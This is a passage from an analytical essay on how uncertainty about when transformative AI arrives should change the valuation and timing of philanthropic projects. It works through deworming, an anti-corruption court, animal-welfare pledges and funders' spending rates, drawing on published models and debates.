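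To include this, add a one-off benefit on the day TAI arrives, which counts only if the court exists by then. Let it be worth ten ordinary years of the court at full strength, or 10 units after allowing for the 20% chance of success. These are the conditional values:

| TAI arrives | Ordinary benefits only | With a transition benefit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 0 | 0 |
| In 10 years | 0.5 | 6.0 |
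| In 25 years | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| In 40 years | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Never | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The campaign is now worth most if TAI arrives soon after the court opens, because the court will have had little time to be abolished and the benefit is only lightly discounted. If TAI arrives in the first five years, which has a 22% chance in the baseline, the court will not exist yet and the campaign is worth nothing.

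| Transition benefit | Expected value | Retained value | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 35% | 69% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 61% | 43% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 87% | 32% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 139% | 23% |

In the last row, the prospect of TAI makes the campaign more valuable than it would be in a world without AI, and late worlds supply a smaller share of its expected value than their 29% probability. Nobody knows which row is right, but the transition benefit is probably close to zero for most institutions. A land registry or a crop research station will do good work, but it's hard to see how either would restrain anyone who controls powerful AI.

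A court might also not survive the moment it was needed. In the theory that Elkins and colleagues test, constitutions end when leaders find the limits on their power too burdensome, and wars and other crises make this more likely. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, but he declared it void in 1937 and replaced it. TAI could be a larger shock than any of the crises in their data. If the court had an even chance of surviving it, a transition benefit of 10 would count as 5, and the share would rise back from 32% to 43%.

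The benefit can also be negative. A court captured by the people it was meant to restrain could give them legal cover. If that did 5 units of harm on arrival, the campaign would be worth only 0.4 units in total, and the late-AI share would be well over 100%, because worlds where AI arrives early would contribute negative value. The share is then no longer a useful summary, so the analyst should report the early and late contributions separately.

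### MacAskill and Taylor on three timelines

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor try to estimate how much the arrival date matters to people who work on making AI go well. They compare worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and they divide impact into two kinds. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Improving that future is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

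People who argue for focusing on short timelines usually point out that takeover risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. MacAskill and Taylor's main point is that this leaves out a term, since averting a takeover is worth less if the future then goes badly for some other reason. Each of them guessed the chance of getting past four other dangers, assuming no takeover and success at each earlier step:

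| Chance of (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values in power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Good collective reflection and bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
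| Value of the future (published product) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates both favour concentrating on timelines in which transformative AI arrives in 2035. A person should concentrate on 2027 timelines instead only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in those than in 2035 timelines on Taylor's numbers, or 54% more on MacAskill's. The note concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now probably meet that condition, and that funders probably don't, because large sums are hard to spend well in a couple of years. For work on improving the future, it tentatively favours timelines around 2045.

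If someone thinks the three dates are equally likely and that they could cut takeover risk by the same amount in each case, late AI (the 2045 date) would account for 23% of their expected impact by Taylor's figures and 28% by MacAskill's. Both shares are below the one-in-three probability of that date.

MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that the ranking is fragile, writing that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the best future in 2027. They also reach it for different reasons. Taylor's drop between 2035 and 2045 comes mostly from worse collective reflection, which MacAskill expects to stay almost level, while his drop comes mostly from the values of the people in power. Both worry that China is more likely to lead by 2045, so anyone who doubts that premise, or doubts that it would be so bad for the long-run future, should raise the 2045 figures.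 Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 also multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which shrinks the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

These numbers are for work on AI and shouldn't be applied to an anti-corruption court, whose ordinary benefits don't depend on anyone averting a takeover. But the court's transition benefit, like the benefit of AI work, does depend on other things going right. The researchers also expect AI progress to be slower after a later arrival, which would give institutions more time to respond. If the extra time doubled the transition benefit for arrivals after year 25, from 10 to 20, the court's late-AI share would rise only from 32% to 35%, because by then the court has probably ceased to exist and discounting has shrunk the remaining benefit.

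### Ord on slow-building work

Ord thinks people working on AI undervalue projects that take at least five years to produce results, such as founding an organisation, a movement or a research field. In his essay for Forethought he gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after considering AI, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

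The baseline supports the reasoning, if not the exact fraction. A project that takes five years to produce its benefits has a 78% chance of doing so before TAI, so it needs to be about 1.3 times as good as one that produces them immediately. A ten-year project needs to be 1.65 times as good. Both requirements are small if the gap is really severalfold.

Slow work depends much more on late AI if its benefits grow. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. A movement whose yearly benefit grows by 10% for 25 years and then levels off has a late-AI share of 72% and retains 25% of its value, compared with 51% and 44% for a constant stream of benefits. (If the growth never stopped, it would exceed the combined 9% a year for discounting and AI, and the expected value would be infinite.) Ord's argument is therefore partly a bet on AI arriving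 late. He intends this, because he wants the community's portfolio to include some work that will be valuable if there turns out to be more time.

He himself objects that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, so early work gets an extra multiplier, which can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. If work today counted double, the ten-year project would have to be 3.3 times as good. The leverage-adjusted weights discussed earlier also favour early work. His examples are also successes, and people who spent a decade on organisations that failed rarely write essays about them, so p, the chance of success, should account for those failures.

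The timing argument also applies to institutions outside AI, but the neglectedness objection mostly doesn't. Nobody expects governments to spend heavily on anti-corruption courts just before TAI arrives, so a funder has less reason to rush. Ord's warning that a later world will look less like today's still applies. He advises against approaches tailored to the present, and an institution designed around today's ministries and technologies would decay faster than assumed in the table's middle rows.

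### Campaigns for animals

Animal advocates have already debated how the possible arrival of transformative AI should affect their own slow work. Their campaigns often win pledges, such as a restaurant chain's promise to buy only cage-free eggs. A pledge is a small institution that helps only as long as the company keeps it. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025) lists prioritizing immediate results more over results five or more years away as one reasonable response.

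A July 2025 review, listed on the EA Forum's *Consequences of AI timelines* page, advised the charity Anima International on how TAI should affect animal advocacy. The two reviewers, who mostly work on AI, spent two or three days on it. They didn't think the field needed radical change yet, but they recommended heavily discounting ordinary campaigns that take ten years or more to help animals. They also recommended counting almost no benefits after AI transforms the world unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. An existing estimate for Anima's work in Poland had assumed that half of the pledges would still be relevant after 37 years. A rough adjustment for AI cut that to 9 years.

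Ignoring everything beyond ten years has been suggested as a very simplified rule that might be workable. It works fairly well for a pledge that starts helping at once. In the baseline, it counts 8.2 units for a constant stream whose expected value is 11.1. It is much too strict for the court, where it counts only 0.5 of the 1.7 units of ordinary benefits. Slow-starting projects already lose value because their benefits arrive late, and the rule also drops benefits that still have a fair chance of arriving.

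A commenter objected that in several plausible futures people would still buy cheap burgers, and that a chain with no human staff might have no reason to drop its egg policy. One reviewer replied that even fairly normal-seeming futures would probably be stranger than the commenter imagined, and that advocates shouldn't assume a pledge keeps its value by default. The reviewers made an exception for decisions that could become locked in. They thought parts of American law were unusually likely to survive the transition, and worried about rules that could keep animal farming going after people no longer had a use for it. They recommended no specific projects, but a campaign that prevented such a rule would have a transition benefit like the court's, and its late-AI share could be low even if the campaign took years to win.

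## Acting now or waiting to see whether AI is late

Worlds where transformative AI arrives late account for 68% of deworming's value. A funder might see this as a good reason to fund deworming eventually but a weak reason to fund it this year. If AI still hasn't transformed the economy in ten years, the funder can pay for deworming then, and the money will have earned interest in the meantime.

The objection calls for a subtraction:

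Value of acting now = value from spending now − value from holding the money and spending it if TAI has not arrived

Holding the money also has some value in worlds where TAI comes first, because the funder still has it to spend. How much the money could achieve in those worlds determines whether acting now or waiting is better.

### Deworming now or in ten years

The flat deworming schedule, with one unit of benefit a year from year 8 to year 48, is worth 5.26 units in the baseline. Suppose the funder instead invests the money at 5% a year and pays for deworming in year 10 if TAI has not arrived. The money then buys 1.65 times as many treatments. Their benefits come ten years later, which multiplies their value by 0.67, and there is a 61% chance that the spending happens. Multiplying these factors gives 67%, so waiting is worth 3.53 units. The 5% interest rate and the 5% hazard rate cancel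 out, so the reduction equals ten years of discounting.

| TAI arrives | Deworming now | Deworming in year 10, with interest |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| In 15 years | 4.4 | 0 |
| In 25 years | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| In 40 years | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| Never | 14.5 | 16.0 |

The last column leaves out the unspent money in the first row. Waiting does better only if TAI takes more than about 50 years, which has an 8% chance.

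Late worlds contribute 3.59 units of value if the funder spends now and 3.24 if the funder waits, so waiting keeps 90% of their value. Early worlds contribute 1.67 units if the funder spends now and only 0.29 if the funder waits. Late worlds account for 68% of deworming's value but only about 20% of what the funder loses by waiting ten years. The objection is largely right about late worlds. The reason to spend now comes mostly from worlds where TAI arrives in ten to twenty-five years, which is soon enough to cut off a delayed programme but too late to cut off one that starts today.

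### When waiting wins

Let m be the good a dollar does if the funder still holds it when TAI arrives, as a fraction of the good a dollar of deworming does today. Summed over the worlds where TAI arrives in the first ten years, the held money is worth 41% × m. Waiting ten years is then worth 67% + 41% × m of the value of spending now, so waiting is better if m is above 80%.

With constant rates, the length of the wait doesn't affect this threshold. For interest rate i, discount rate r and hazard rate h, waiting wins if

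i > r + h × (1 − m)

To justify waiting, money has to earn more than 9% a year if it is useless after TAI arrives, more than 6.5% if it is half as useful as before, and more than 4% if it is just as useful. If the whole 1.4 points that GiveWell allows for upheaval were for AI, the discount rate r would be 2.6% and the threshold for m would fall from 80% to 52%.

Under a constant hazard rate, waiting also teaches us nothing about when TAI will arrive. After ten years without TAI, it is as likely to arrive in the following year as it was at the start. Most people would instead take those ten years as evidence that AI is late. On the timeline with a 20% chance of "never" and a 7.1% hazard otherwise, the chance of "never" rises to 34% if TAI has not arrived by year 10. Deworming is then a better purchase than it was at the start. On this timeline, waiting is worth 82% as much as spending now,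 and the threshold for m is 42%. So the case for waiting is strongest for someone who thinks TAI might never come and expects to learn whether it will.

### Opportunities that don't keep

The 67% depends on the funder being able to buy the same thing in ten years at the same price. Even if AI arrives late, waiting does nothing for the children who are small now. A toddler who misses a programme for under-twos will be eleven or twelve in ten years, and the money will help a different toddler. If all children count equally, this doesn't change the total.

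The best opportunities may also be gone in ten years, because other donors may have funded them or the disease may have declined. If the best remaining programme then does half as much good per dollar, waiting is worth 34% of spending now instead of 67%, and m would have to be above 1.6.

Slow projects raise a different problem, because money held until TAI is close can't fund them in time. With constant rates, a court that takes five years to found still gets the same 67% as deworming, because the wait postpones everything equally. Mousa lists clinical trial networks in poor countries and the capacity to approve new drugs as investments with long lead times that might matter if AI speeds up medical research. A funder who waits for a clear sign that TAI is coming will have to spend on something faster, so m should be the value of the best fast use of money at that time.

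### Cook's spending model

Cook's 2022 post has a model that deals with several of these points at once. A funder divides yearly spending between fast interventions, which here help for only a year, and slow ones. The funder's money M earns interest at rate i and falls with spending on fast interventions (x_F) and slow ones (x_S):

Yearly change in M = i × M − x_F − x_S

Spending on slow interventions adds to a stock B of past work that is still doing good. The stock depreciates at a yearly rate λ as its effects wear off:

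Yearly change in B = c_S × x_S^α_S − λ × B

The constants c_S and c_F set how effective each kind of spending is. The exponents α_S and α_F are below 1 when returns diminish, so that doubling a year's spending less than doubles the good it does. In each year t, the good done is

[(c_F × x_F)^α_F + B] × (chance of no AGI by t) + p × M^α_F × (chance that AGI arrives at t)

The last term covers the chance p that the funder gets one year's warning of AGI and spends everything left on fast interventions. Cook multiplies each year's total by e^(−kt), where k is a discount rate for everything except AGI, and finds the spending schedule that maximizes the sum over all years.

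Cook gives two examples. In both, the best fast intervention does 5 times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run. Capital grows by 5% a year, the discount rate is 3%, returns diminish equally for both kinds, and there is a 50% chance of a warning. The first example has a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2061. The second has 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and the best schedule spends more on fast interventions. He adds that some of the fast spending has nothing to do with AI and happens because the funder has already bought the best slow interventions.

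A simplified calculation shows how much the comparison depends on the timeline. The two figures, 5 and a quarter, imply that a slow intervention does 20 times its first year's good over its life, so the stock depreciates by about 5% a year. If we ignore diminishing returns and replace each timeline with a constant hazard rate from 2022 that has the same median, a dollar on slow interventions does 2.5 times as much good as a dollar on fast ones if AGI never comes, 1.7 times as much on the first timeline and 1.2 times as much on the second. Fast interventions do more good per dollar once the hazard rate passes about 12%, and the October 2026 Metaculus median implies a rate of about 16%.

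Cook says he built the model to illustrate rather than to guide decisions, and that it is not very robust and is sensitive to its inputs. He had to fit the AGI timeline into a finite period, which creates a jump in the probabilities, and he calls his treatment of the other discount rate slapdash. The model also assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same over time, so a funder who worries that they will disappear can account for this only by raising k.

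The warning is the least realistic part. A commenter who found concrete examples hard to come up with suggested that a funder with a year's notice could buy stopgaps, such as a year of HIV treatment or cheap mosquito nets that last only one season. These would be worth buying if a friendly superintelligence then kept the same people alive. By 2025, in the thread ScienceMon started, Cook agreed that "dumping" money at the last minute was a bit silly, though he still thought spending faster made sense.

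### Whether money is any use after AI arrives

Apart from the warning, money left over when AGI arrives has no value in Cook's model. He defended this assumption to ScienceMon, guessing that AGI would most likely lead to people dying or losing control, and that even good outcomes would be too strange for private capital to matter in the usual way. Caleb Maresca disagreed, pointing to people who might lose their work and to animals, which could still be suffering in a future that goes well for humans.

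Jackson Wagner took a position between them. He thought Maresca was betting on one rather specific future. He also thought money would eventually stop being useful, but he expected a transition period first. Ordinary people could still influence events during that period and would know better what mattered, with the drawback that everyone else would have noticed by then too.

MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson make the boldest case for waiting in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 podcast about research in progress. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. They would then spend most of the money during the rapid AI progress itself, when AI workers could remove the hiring bottleneck that limits charities today. In the deworming example,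 if the funder's money had grown tenfold whenever TAI arrived in the first decade, each dollar would need to do only a tenth as much good as a dollar of deworming today for waiting to be the better choice.

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replied that other donors' money would grow just as fast, because most people who expect a takeoff already hold AI shares. In her example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the money grew tenfold, the donor would have $10 billion while others gave $1 trillion a year, or about 1% of the total. She also argued that organisations need calendar time to find out what works and to build trust, which money can't speed up. The podcast's counter-considerations include crowding out, and MacAskill worries that the whole argument for saving fails if good philanthropy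 depends on real-world learning that AI labour can't speed up.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the comments, called MacAskill's position "bonkers", arguing that by the time the money had grown, people would be dead, would already have lost, or would have more funding than they needed. Carol N traced the disagreement partly to values. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so he puts less weight on preventing extinction and more on shaping what follows.

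These arguments are about money for making AI go well. For global health, m depends on how long poor people stay poor after TAI arrives. If AI takes ten years to reach a village, bed nets bought in the meantime would still save lives, and a held dollar could keep much of its value. If abundance arrives quickly, m is close to zero.

### How fast to give

Few funders can spend everything at once without waste, so most must decide what fraction to spend each year. If each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, and money is worthless after TAI, the best plan is to spend a constant fraction of what remains each year, equal to the discount rate plus the hazard rate. That is 9% in the baseline, 4% if TAI never comes, and 20% if the hazard rate is 16%. The interest rate does not affect this fraction, because higher returns make waiting more attractive but also leave more to spend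 now.

Berger and Favaloro (2022) reached a similar figure with a different method in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*. In principle, they would rank every grant they could make over the next 50 years by cost-effectiveness, discounting the cost of later grants by the return on assets, and fund them in that order until the money ran out. A rough simulation of this method suggested spending 8–10% of the remaining assets each year.

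Models of AI safety spending give a wider range. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year if the median AGI date is around 2050. If the median is only a decade away, the best rate is 5% a year for that decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not appeared by then. The model counts money left over after a safe AGI as useful. An earlier draft didn't, and its best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it at once. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively put the right rate at 5% or more, and in some cases up to 35%.

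According to Carol N, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while she would raise that to 30–50%. Ignoring investment growth, the draft's figure works out to about 1.5% of the remaining money a year and hers to 10–20%.

Short timelines favour faster giving to some programmes but not others. With a 16% hazard, a deworming programme is worth 1.0 units, and holding the money is better if it would do more than 0.95 units of good once TAI arrived. In the baseline, that threshold is 4.2 units. Someone who expects held money to do 2 units of good should therefore fund deworming on the baseline timeline and hold the money on the shorter one. For a fast programme, whose value doesn't fall as the timeline shortens, the threshold rises with the hazard rate. ScienceMon's argument for giving quickly to global health is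 sound for bed nets, but if a donor applies it to schooling, much of the benefit will come too late.

### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion

The largest recent decision to spend faster has only a little to do with AI timelines. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) set out the original plan in December. Seven months later, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised the figure almost sixfold, to about as much as Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025.

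Its main reason is that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from its largest funder, Good Ventures, and from others. Donors together do the most good if they spread their spending over time, so those with money now should spend it before the others give, while the best funding gaps are still open. Organisations also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums well.

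TAI is a secondary reason to spend faster. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures think that TAI, if the world handles it safely, could make people far richer and reduce the need for global health giving. The likelier TAI is and the sooner it might arrive, the stronger the case for spending a fixed pot quickly. The third reason is that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend quickly, and Coefficient Giving became more willing to agree because it expected more money later.

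Spending faster means funding less cost-effective grants. Coefficient Giving halved its funding bar, from about 2,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year to about 1,000 times. It equates the new bar to roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell reports in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it had already lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark earlier in the year, which might add about $90 million in grants. Even so, applying the baseline timeline to the Indian deworming grants that GiveWell rated at 8 times its benchmark would lower them to between 3 and 4 times, below both bars.

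The new money goes mainly to work that produces benefits sooner. Recent grants include vaccination teams in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the antibiotic azithromycin for infants in Burkina Faso. Azithromycin cut child deaths by about 14% in a large trial. Coefficient Giving estimated in 2024 that health accounts for 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's portfolio. A surge of spending on saving lives is easy to defend on almost any timeline, because most of its value doesn't depend on TAI arriving late.

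The bet on future donors is much riskier. Coefficient Giving says their money depends on the value of some extremely volatile assets, which it doesn't name. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) made a similar argument about one likely source, employees of the AI company Anthropic, who may have billions of dollars to give once they can sell their shares. Conrad reports that some grantmakers are raising their spending this year to prepare for such an influx of donations.

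If the new money comes from AI companies, it will be most plentiful in worlds where AI advances quickly, which are also the worlds where slow programmes are worth least. In a late world, AI company shares may be worth less, and more of the work will still need doing. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats low or zero future funding as about as likely as funding far above expectations. A funder who spends early would have little left if the other donors never came and AI was late, and late worlds account for most of the value of slow programmes.
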